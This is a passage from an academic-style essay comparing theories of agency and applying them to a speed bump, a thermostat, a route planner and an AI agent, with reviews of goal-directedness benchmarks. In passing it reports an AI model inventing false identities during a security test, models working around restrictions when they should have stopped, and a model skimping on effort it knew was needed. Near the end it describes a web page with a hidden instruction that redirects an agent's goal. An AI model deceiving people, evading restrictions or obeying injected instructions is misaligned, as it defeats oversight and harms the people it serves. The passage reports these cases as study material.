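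Other critics think Hayles counts too much as cognition. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, she answers two writers who study how living things use signs. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon argues that what software does really expresses its programmers' intentions. Wendy Wheeler adds that without a human-written program, a computer is just an inert collection of materials. Hayles agrees that computers are not autonomous, but she denies that cognition requires autonomy. She calls that requirement "biologism", meaning reasoning about computers as if they had to work like organisms. In her view, computers evolve through their partnership with people.

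She also suggests that doing the cognitive work of the world's computers might take all 7.4 billion people then alive, working full time. This shows how much computers accomplish, but it doesn't answer Deacon, because a crane also does the work of many people and nobody thinks it understands what it is lifting.

John Cayley, a poet who writes with computer code, similarly objects that a program handles formal symbols that look like words but mean something only when a person reads them. *Taroko Gorge* "knows" only what Montfort built into it. Cayley therefore doesn't think writers and programs form a cognitive assemblage. He prefers to call them codependent, because they rely on each other without sharing any thought. Drawing on her earlier arguments, Hayles could reply that meaning lies in consequences and that words also get meaning from other words.

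Cayley is persuasive about *Taroko Gorge*, because nothing in one line of the poem affects how the program chooses the next. But an error message changes what the shop owner's agent does next, and customers stop paying twice, even if nobody reads the message. If meaning lies in consequences, the message had meaning before any person saw it. Cayley could reply that double charges matter only because they matter to people. Hayles could accept this, since she thinks meaning circulates between people and machines and need not begin in the machine.

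### Where the four cases fall

Hayles would class the speed bump as a noncognizer because it senses nothing and has only one response. In her vocabulary it is an agent, which engineers have harnessed to slow traffic.

The thermostat is also a noncognizer by the five criteria, although it senses. It can still belong to a cognitive assemblage, for instance when someone reads its display and decides to call a repairman. A more elaborate thermostat might count as a cognizer if it recorded when a family got up and used that record to warm the house beforehand, because it would then both learn and anticipate.

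The route planner counts as a cognizer if it learns from past journeys. It forms a cognitive assemblage with the driver, the satellites that locate the car and the other drivers whose phones report the traffic. On Hayles's scale it would probably rank low, perhaps near the sunflower.

In Hayles's terms, the **AI agent** is a cognizer and an actor. It meets the criteria more fully than ChatGPT 3.5 did, because it can sense the results of its actions and adjust. Hayles would probably rank it well above the planner for its flexibility, but under her criteria it would get no credit for continuing to work on the double charges after its first repair failed.

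## Theories that spread agency over people and machines but grade it

Hayles's drone crew, whose members each interpret what the last one passed on, has a well-known forerunner in the navigators on the bridge of a navy ship. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins boarded the ship in November 1980 to study what its steam plant operators knew. But he recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that the book grew out of a day he spent with the navigators on the way to Seattle.

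### How a crew computes a position

One person can usually navigate a large ship in open water, but near a port the work may be too much for one person, so a team takes over. On one ship Hutchins studied, up to ten people repeated the same cycle about every three minutes. Observers on the two sides of the ship aimed sights at three landmarks and read the compass direction, or bearing, of each from a scale linked to the gyrocompass. They reported the numbers by intercom, and a recorder wrote them down and repeated them aloud. A plotter then drew each bearing on the chart as a line that passed through the ship's position.

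Two lines of bearing are enough to fix a ship's position. The team draws three, which form a small triangle because no reading is perfect. If an observer reports 157 degrees when the true bearing is 137, and the landmark is two miles away, the line misses the ship by about 0.7 miles and the plotter sees a triangle that is far too big. The observer may not notice the mistake. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that an observer can treat a bearing as three digits, while the plotter has to think of it as a direction. They found surprisingly many errors in the teams they watched, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them.

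That reliability belongs to the team, since its members kept making mistakes. Hutchins concluded that the team is itself a cognitive system, with properties its members lack. This is narrower than Latour's claim that things are actors. It is also easier to check, because a researcher can follow a bearing from the landmark to the chart and see what each person and instrument does to it.

The parts also contribute in different ways. The gyrocompass supplies a direction and the chart keeps the lines in place, but a person has to notice that a triangle is too big and work out why. Sailors start with the simplest jobs and move up along the path that the information takes, so the plotter has usually been an observer and can often guess what went wrong. Others turned these differences into a scale of agency, though Hutchins did not.

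### Three levels of action

In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action", 2002), the German sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer ask who flies tourists to Tenerife. They accept the pilot, the airline and even the autopilot as answers, much as Latour credited a B-52's flight to the Air Force. But they also want to say what each contributes. They take three features that the British sociologist Anthony Giddens treated as aspects of a single concept of action and turn them into levels, each with its own degrees.

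- *Causing a change* is the lowest level and corresponds to Latour's notion of an actor. It ranges from a brief disturbance to a lasting reorganization of what people do.
- *Being able to do otherwise* ranges from choosing among a few given options, as a program does with an if/else command, to generating new options.
- *Acting on intentions* ranges from cases where others attribute simple dispositions to something, to cases where it uses a complex vocabulary of intentions to control its own behavior.

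A bank clerk and a cash machine both hand over money, so at the lowest level they do the same thing. They differ when a customer changes her mind and wants a smaller sum in small bills. The clerk can adjust, but the machine, at least in 2002, carried on with its program.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer complained that ANT's vocabulary couldn't distinguish even the two lower levels. Like ANT, they refused to decide in advance who or what acts, and they proposed investigating which level a person or machine reaches in each case. People don't always reach the highest level, and Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, suggests that only about five percent of what they do rests on considered intentions.

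The highest level is easier to reach than it sounds, because it doesn't require consciousness. On Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's account, a chess program can't literally want to win, but people can interpret it as if it did. Some software goes further and organizes its own work around stored items called beliefs, desires and intentions. But if it is enough for others to attribute a disposition, even a thermostat might qualify because someone says that it "thinks" the room is warm. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer would not see this as a problem, since they hold that even human action depends on people attributing it to one another. Still, it means that whether a machine reaches the top level depends partly on how people talk about it.

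Rammert also graded technical objects separately. His scale runs from passive objects such as hammers, through "re-active" systems with feedback such as adaptive heating, to machines that start their own programs and finally machines that coordinate with each other. A brake can move up the whole scale as engineers add a motor, a sensor, a program that starts braking by itself, and communication with the brakes on other wheels. He says that talk of agency adds nothing on the first two or even three grades, where mechanical terms are enough. This fits awkwardly with the 2002 model, which places speed bumps on its lowest level of agency. That level seems to be there so that people and things can be compared at all, and calling the bump an agent explains nothing further about it.

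### Agency at second hand

The British anthropologist Alfred Gell graded agency by where it comes from. In *Art and Agency* (1998), he called beings with intentions *primary agents*. *Secondary agents* are artifacts, such as dolls, cars and works of art, through which primary agents carry out their intentions in other places and at other times. A soldier who lays a mine can injure someone long after he has left. For Gell, the mine really is an agent in relation to its victim, but only because the soldier's agency reaches the victim through it.

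Gell's idea of a secondary agent fits the speed bump, which Latour described as full of engineers and chancellors, and the thermostat and route planner, which work toward goals that somebody else set. An AI agent is harder to classify. It gets its task from a person, but when Mythos 5 invented false identities during its security test, it was not carrying out anyone's intention to create them. Gell could still call it a secondary agent because its original goal came from people, but "secondary" would then describe the origin of the goal and little of how the agent pursued it.

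### Three criteria and a point of view

In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set three criteria for being an agent that can be tested without asking about minds. A system is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, *autonomous* if it can change its state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes. A system can be autonomous without being interactive, although Fourie describes the criteria as progressively more demanding. A swinging pendulum, for example, keeps changing its state without any stimulus, but it is not adaptable and, for someone who just watches it swing, not interactive.

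Floridi and Sanders add that whether a system meets the criteria depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that someone chooses to observe. To an observer who can see a boiler switching on and off but has no thermometer, the heating seems autonomous because it appears to change by itself. Once she can also read the temperature, she can see that each change is a response to it, so the heating is interactive but not autonomous.

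The table places the four cases on both scales. Its ratings on Floridi and Sanders's criteria assume that an observer sees a device's external inputs and its actions, and that the AI agent's scaffold is part of the agent.

| | Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer | Floridi and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | Causes a change | Meets no criterion |
| Thermostat | Can do otherwise, with two fixed options | Interactive |
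| Route planner | Can do otherwise, and works out its own options | Interactive; adaptable if it learns from past journeys |
| AI agent | Acts on intentions, since it writes plans that guide its next steps | Interactive and autonomous; adaptable for some observers |

The speed bump is the simplest example of how the two scales differ. It changes what drivers do but not its own state, so it ranks at the bottom of one scale and has no place on the other.

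They also disagree about planning. According to Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's later work treats navigation systems as a more sophisticated case of being able to do otherwise, because they calculate the available routes themselves. A thermostat only switches between two states that its designers provided. That difference doesn't matter under Floridi and Sanders's criteria. A planner with a fixed table of travel times gets the same result as an ordinary thermostat, and neither counts as an agent. A thermostat that learns a family's routine and starts the boiler by its own clock does count, because it meets all three criteria.

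It is hard to say whether the AI agent is adaptable. The shop owner sees it respond differently after a failed repair, or after it reads notes from an earlier session, so its rules seem to her to change. An engineer who can inspect the model may find that it has applied the same fixed rule to different text since training ended. Both are right at their own level of abstraction. Whether the model keeps learning doesn't affect the agent's place on the other scale, because a system can guide itself by written plans either way.

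Making whether a machine counts as an agent depend on the observer is useful because it forces people who disagree to say what they are looking at. But a machine may then stop being an agent as people come to understand it better, because every method of learning looks like a fixed rule to someone who can see all of it. Floridi and Sanders could answer that the same would be true of a person whose brain someone could observe completely. That answer is consistent, but it makes their criteria a poor guide for engineers, who usually see much of what happens inside a system and still need to know what it will do.

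### Floridi on agency without intelligence

Floridi has since argued that AI separates successful action from intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he reports that a language model gave a "kindly idiotic" answer when asked to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. But he thought the comparison with parrots was only partly right, because language models rearrange what they have learned in new ways. Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, summarizes his view that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

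The riddle about Laura is weak evidence for this. Current models answer such questions easily, but their success does not refute Floridi either, since he holds that a system can succeed without understanding anything. He needs an argument that success on long and varied tasks doesn't require understanding, and examples of failure can't provide one.

He also disagrees with Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, who would put the shop owner's agent on the level of intentions because of how it steers itself. He credits it with agency but not intention. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier disputes his view that language models lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents. Van Lier would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. The shop owner's agent is an interesting case for that standard because whether to fix the website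 was up to the owner, but she left it to the agent to decide which repair to try.

### Groups that have goals

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that the many people and things contributing to an action can share a single goal that belongs to them together. Fourie reports that List defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and acts on its environment on the basis of both. Firms, courts and states can qualify, and List thinks that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware".

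List and Pettit's best-known argument concerns voting. Suppose a council committee will build a speed bump on a street if and only if cars go too fast there and a bump would slow them.

| | Cars go too fast | A bump would slow them | Build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but most members accept each condition and most reject what follows from the two together. To act consistently, the committee has to adopt at least one view that most of its members reject. For instance, it could follow the votes on the two conditions and build a bump that only Ann wanted. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent results for every combination of consistent members if it treats all members equally and settles every question in the same way, from their views on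 that question alone.

A group that avoids such contradictions therefore has views of its own, in the sense that nobody can work out its view on a question just by counting its members' views. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie also reports, replies that intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, so people speak of a group's intentions only "as if" it had them. He could add that Ann, Ben and Carla all intended to follow the voting rule, but this explains the bump only together with the rule and what the committee had already decided. List holds that social scientists can't make sense of such groups without treating them as goal-directed, which doesn't require the groups to be conscious. If Velasquez is right that intentions require consciousness, his argument applies equally to AI agents that aren't conscious.

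The most useful part of this account for theories of nonhuman agency is that a whole can have a goal that some of its parts lack. A ship's navigation team could qualify as a group agent that wants to keep the ship off the rocks and marks on a chart where it believes the ship is, but that wouldn't mean the chart has a goal. Latour credited purposeful action to the air force and not to its pilots, whereas List and Pettit can credit it to both without crediting it to the runways.

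### Whether a scale must put people at the top

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, object to measuring agency at all. They argue that agency emerges in social interaction rather than being a quantity located in an individual, and that it can change with the observer and the setting. A defender of ANT's symmetry between people and things could add that every scale puts humans back at the top. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, for example, took their levels from Giddens's theory of human action, so machines rise on their scale by becoming more like people.

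Schrape's revision of the scale gives this objection some support. He splits the middle level into choosing among given options and creating new ones. He also adds a level above intentional action called *cognitive transfer*, the ability to apply experience from one part of life to another. His examples include John Boyd Dunlop, who had worked with rubber as a veterinarian before he developed the air-filled bicycle tire. Schrape notes that researchers have considered this ability a hallmark of human cognition. In March 2025, he thought that chatbots might already have reached intentional action to some extent, but that AI still had little capacity for cognitive transfer. An ANT researcher could fairly suspect that whenever machines reach the top level, somebody will add a higher one.

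Even if the suspicion is right, the added rung describes a real ability, transferring experience between fields, and researchers can test a machine for it. A machine that passes belongs on that rung, whoever the designers of the scale had in mind.

The other reply is that a scale can rank capacities without ranking worth. A route planner is much better than a baby at comparing journeys, but nobody concludes that it matters more. Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, argues that crediting machines with agency takes nothing away from humans. He thinks a person and a machine can play equal parts in a task while remaining different kinds of being. The law similarly separates capacity from standing. Fourie points out that newborn babies are legal persons, although they can't make contracts.

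People sometimes infer worth from capacity, so the distinction between the two needs defending each time someone uses a scale. It also helps to state the purpose of a ranking. A system's ability to work out another route matters for predicting how it will respond to a closed bridge. But if the aim is to slow cars at three in the morning, the ranking should depend on what will still be there, and a speed bump outranks a police officer. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer already allow for this at their lowest level, where they grade a change by how long it lasts.

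## What separates a thermostat from a planner, and where current AI falls

On Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's scale, a machine can reach the level of intentions partly because people describe it as having them. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked when such descriptions are justified, and AI researchers have since turned some of their answers into tests and formulas.

### Three beliefs about the temperature

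John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat has beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or fine. He admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, but thought it legitimate to describe it that way. He also thought such descriptions become useful for machines whose workings people only partly know.

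The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made usefulness the main test. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The *design stance* relies on how it was designed to work. The *intentional stance* treats it "as if it were a rational agent" that chooses what to do based on its beliefs and desires (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018).

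The intentional stance is a poor choice for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and physics does. It works well for a chess computer, because an opponent can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact for which the stance makes sense.

### Agent or device

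Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of what a system has done. On one, it is a *device* that follows a rule linking inputs to outputs. On the other, it is an *agent* that acts to achieve a goal, with some mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

**P(agent) = A / (A + D)**

where A is the probability of the observed behavior if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and D is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

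The test compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device could respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent would be heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to one that it was an agent. "Agent" was also the more likely explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple rule explained that route even less well.

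The method has to choose between its two explanations even when both are bad. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 percent probability that it was a device, although no rule predicted its moves.

A thermostat is on what Orseau and colleagues call the "knife edge". The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has an advantage. They contrast this with the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network chooses a move from the current position without looking ahead. Describing it as a rule would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. So the method doesn't identify planners, because it can classify something as an agent even if it never compares possible futures.

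### If actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out a weakness in any method that looks only at what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. Its behavior is ideal for stopping the water, but the rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

Their own definition of an agent is a system that would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction one time in four. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it tries to go left, 30 percent. If researchers make the floor so slippery that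 the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, aiming left becomes its best choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change and wants the cheese will do that.

Two further checks show what the mouse is after. If researchers stop its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, it should stop adjusting to how slippery the floor is. That would show that it wanted to be in the right-hand square only to get the cheese. And if its choices have no effect on anything, they should stop depending on where the cheese is. If they still depend on it, the mouse wasn't making them for their results.

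Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly, but only under strong assumptions. For example, the agents must always choose the best option and must be able to find out about every change. Real mice and people often meet neither condition, so a failed test may only mean that the subject was confused.

### A thermostat and a planner heat a room

A made-up example illustrates the difference between the two devices. Suppose a room warms by 1 °C for each hour its heater is on and cools by 1 °C for each hour it is off. At 3 a.m. the room is at 20 °C, and the family wants it to stay at 19 °C or above until 10 a.m.

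A simple thermostat measures the room's temperature once an hour. It sends the signal "on" if the temperature is below 20 °C and "off" otherwise. Over seven hours, the room therefore alternates between 19 and 20 °C, and the heater runs for three hours.

A planner controls an identical room. Its model contains the two rates and the price of electricity. Every hour it compares the possible heating schedules and chooses the cheapest one that keeps the room warm enough. If several cost the same, it chooses one that keeps the room as close to 20 °C as possible. An hour of heating uses 2 kilowatt-hours at 30 cents each, and every workable schedule needs at least three hours, so the planner can't spend less than the thermostat's $1.80. On an ordinary night, someone watching the two rooms might not be able to tell which one the planner controlled.

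An electrician crosses the wires, so that "on" stops the heater and "off" starts it. At 3 a.m. the thermostat reads 20 °C and sends "off", which starts the heater. An hour later the room is at 21 °C, and the thermostat sends "off" again. It keeps doing so, and by 10 a.m. the room is at 27 °C. A planner may also start with "off", expecting the room to cool to 19 °C. When it reads 21 °C instead, it corrects its model and from then on sends "off" when the room needs heat.

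**Night power becomes cheap.** With the wires back in order, the power company cuts the price to 10 cents until 6 a.m. The thermostat heats as before, for one cheap hour and two expensive ones. The planner heats for three hours straight, warming the room to 23 °C by 6 a.m., then uses no more power as the room cools to 19 °C by 10 a.m.

| | Thermostat | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | Stays at 19–20 °C; $1.80 | Stays at 19–21 °C; $1.80 |
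| Wires crossed | Climbs to 27 °C; $4.20 | Stays at 19–21 °C; $1.80 |
| Cheap power until 6 a.m. | Stays at 19–20 °C; $1.40 | Climbs to 23 °C, then cools to 19 °C; $0.60 |

Crossing the wires is a version of Kenton and colleagues' test, and the thermostat fails it. The planner passes only because it can correct its model. If engineers had made the model permanent, the planner would keep sending "off" to cool a room that kept getting hotter. So to pass, a system that compares predicted results must also revise its predictions in response to evidence.

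The cheap power is not a fair test of whether the thermostat has a goal, since saving money was never its job. A caretaker told to keep the room at 20 °C whatever the cost of power would ignore the price too. But the price test does separate the planner from another device that passes the wire test. Suppose someone adds a small program to the thermostat that swaps the two signals whenever the temperature moves the wrong way. This thermostat would recover from the crossed wires without predicting anything, but it would not heat a room at 4 a.m. because of what power will cost at 8. Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent, just as they allow their mouse to learn about the ice by trial and error. Their definition therefore covers both planners and simpler things.

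### Counting the designers

Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater somebody has changed to cool the room. An existing thermostat would not adapt to this change, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change. The larger system, made up of the thermostat and the process that created it, is therefore an agent because it does adapt.

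A speed bump together with the officials who order it would also pass this test, since they would stop ordering speed bumps if these made drivers speed up. Almost anything might pass in this way, but in both cases people do all the adapting. When the room is at 21 °C and rising at 4 a.m., no designer is adjusting the thermostat, and it only follows its rule. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

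They say the same about most programs that learn from rewards. Training would have produced different behavior in a different world, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished program usually doesn't, because its rule no longer changes.

An AI agent's model is usually fixed after training too, but what the agent does depends on the text it receives. If an agent ran the heater and kept a log of its signals and the readings, it could infer from the log that someone had crossed the wires and start sending the opposite signals without being retrained. Its fixed rule includes a way of responding to information about the effects of its own actions, which the definition requires. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies the definition to AI systems and calls it "functional agency" because it concerns how a system behaves, not whether it has experiences.

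### A formula for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a number. Like Dennett, they ask how well a goal predicts behavior. In slightly simplified notation, a system's goal-directedness toward a particular goal is

**G = max over m of E [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]**

- *d* is a decision the system makes, and *s* is what it can observe when it makes it.
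- *n* is the number of options. Someone guessing at random would give each option a probability of 1/*n*.
- *m* is a model that predicts decisions from the goal, so *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability it gives to the decision the system actually made. There is one such model for each level of success at the goal, from the worst possible to the best. Each is as random as it can be while still reaching its level, so that it assumes nothing else about the system.
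- The difference between the logarithms is how much better the model predicted the decision than a random guess would have.
- Σ adds up these differences over all the decisions, and E takes the average over how the system really behaves.
- "Max over *m*" means that the score uses whichever level of success predicts the system best. A clumsy system can therefore still get credit for trying.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 80 percent. Its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess between two options, it is log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two options.

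The score is zero for a system that acts at random, and for a goal that the system cannot affect. Changing the units used to measure success doesn't change the score. The score is lower for easier goals, because success is weaker evidence that a system was trying when many ways of acting would succeed. In a simulated world with a cliff, the researchers enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, and the score of the best possible behavior fell.

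The thermostat can score as well as the planner on this measure. Suppose the room is always at either 18 or 22 °C, and the goal is to bring it closer to 20 °C. Both make the right choice every time and score 0.69 per decision. If the thermostat's wires are crossed, it makes the wrong choice every time but still scores 0.69, because a model of a system trying to fail predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention this property and say that one could give such systems a negative score. Even then, the formula would distinguish the thermostat from the planner only if someone had crossed the wires, since it measures behavior in the conditions the system actually meets.

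The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. If "doing exactly what it did" counts as a goal, any system that never acts at random is maximally goal-directed toward that goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would reveal little.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalize this worry. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call a set of such choices a *reference frame*.

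An observer can draw the boundary of a heating system with or without the boiler. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. Goals are the hardest to pin down, because any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. The observer also has to decide which changes in behavior count as adjusting.

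Abel and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a thermostat is an agent without naming a frame. They argue for this philosophically and leave a mathematical proof for later work. Their conclusion resembles Floridi and Sanders's view that agency depends on the level of abstraction.

Abel and colleagues are right that the choices are necessary, but calling them "arbitrary" goes too far. A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but once everyone agrees to measure against the road, one car really is faster than another. Similarly, suppose people agree to leave out the designers, treat the temperature as the goal, and count only a change in how the system uses its signals as adjusting. Crossing the wires then shows a difference between the thermostat and the planner that no observer invented. This frame is also useful for predicting what will happen overnight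 with nobody around to help, and Abel and colleagues mention this kind of usefulness as one possible way to choose a frame.

### How hard language models try

In tests on AI, ability and goal-directedness are easy to confuse. A model that fails a task may not have been able to do it, or it may not have used the abilities it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these with a score of their own:

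**GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)**

Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average. A model could reach 17 cm if it used its measuring skills fully, but it only reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by using them fully.

The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by 10 percent. The researchers estimated what full effort would achieve by testing each model's measuring on its own and running simulations with the errors it made.

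Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring out its full abilities.

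The two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did very well on a task in which the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Of these tasks, this one comes closest to crossing the wires, because a model had to notice when an action didn't have the expected effect and compensate.

These tests date from March and April 2025, and current models are far more capable. The scores also have two limits that would remain with newer models. First, they measure effort only toward the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal instead. Second, the scores show how fully a system uses its abilities, but not whether it can plan. A thermostat would presumably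 get a perfect score for heating a room, because it always makes full use of its one small ability.

### Looking inside the model

An earlier section left open whether an AI agent represents a future state or only writes sentences about one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for evidence inside a fairly small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it text maps of grids with walls and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time.

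The model made the best available move 97 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 percent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model also went after useless keys. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its bad moves were steps toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

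The researchers trained small programs called *probes* to read information from the model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the map, classifying about 70 percent of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their real positions. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing its goal competently with an inaccurate picture of the grid.

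Another probe was used to predict the model's next moves before it made them. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time, against 25 percent for random guessing. Using activity recorded before the reasoning began, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly only about 7 percent of the time, but random guessing would do so about 0.1 percent of the time.

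So this model held some information about squares it had not yet reached and moves it had not yet made. This is better evidence than any self-report from the model, but it does not prove that the model was using a plan, because a probe can find information that plays no part in a decision. When the researchers altered the model's activity to test this, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and they say the causal link remains unproven.

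Arghal and colleagues also cite Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which argues that purely behavioral measures fail when goals are vague or several agents interact. Examining a system's internals helps only partly, because the researchers in the grid study still had to know the goal before they could look for it.

### Choosing experiments

A grid is a poor test of the strongest current models. A research problem is harder because it requires deciding which experiment is worth running before knowing the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make that decision on eight problems typical of research at leading AI companies.

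The benchmark separated choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test, the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, and the Researcher then designed the next experiment. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The benchmark compared models with 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same programming model. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard.

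The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of the experts' runs. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up, so the recent gains are mostly in how quickly models find a good answer.

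This is strong evidence of planning in the sense used here. Choosing experiments badly wastes hours of computing time, so doing well requires some idea of what each experiment is likely to show. When a result contradicts expectations, the next experiment has to take that into account, much as the planner corrected its model after reading 21 °C. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick, clear feedback, so models may do worse where success is harder to recognize. The benchmark also gives every model its goal, so it can't show what goals a model would pursue if it weren't given one.

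Evidence about persistence also comes from less orderly settings. A thermostat has no way to work around a restriction, but Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions, they had often worked around one instead of stopping.

Current AI agents therefore belong with the planner. They change what they do when their actions have unexpected effects, and the best of them choose well among actions whose results they can only predict. It is less certain how steadily they hold on to a goal. Irrelevant details in the text, like the useless keys, can pull a model off course, although nobody has shown that the strongest models are equally susceptible.

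### The case against calling them agents

The computer scientists Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett (not Jane Bennett) think such unsteadiness is fundamental. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), they argue that we can say an agent has goals only if it is a single identifiable agent that lasts over time and behaves consistently. They list four features of language models, which they call pathologies, that undermine these conditions.

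- A model is *stateless*. It keeps nothing from one exchange to the next unless someone includes it in the new input.
- It is *stochastic*. The same input can produce different outputs, because the model picks words partly at random.
- It is *semantically sensitive*. A small change in wording can change the result a great deal.
- It is *linguistically intermediated*. It deals with the world only through text, so it receives descriptions of things instead of perceiving them.

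A scaffold can supply memory, tools and planning routines, but Perrier and Bennett think these hide the problems without fixing them. A stored memory is more text for the model to read, and the model may contradict it. When two agents run on the same model and share part of their memory, it is unclear whether they are really two agents.

They consider the reply that people are inconsistent too, and answer that a person continues to exist however others describe them, while an AI agent's identity depends on the text that defines it. This difference matters in practice. If someone hides an instruction in a web page that the shop owner's agent reads, the agent may start working toward a different goal.

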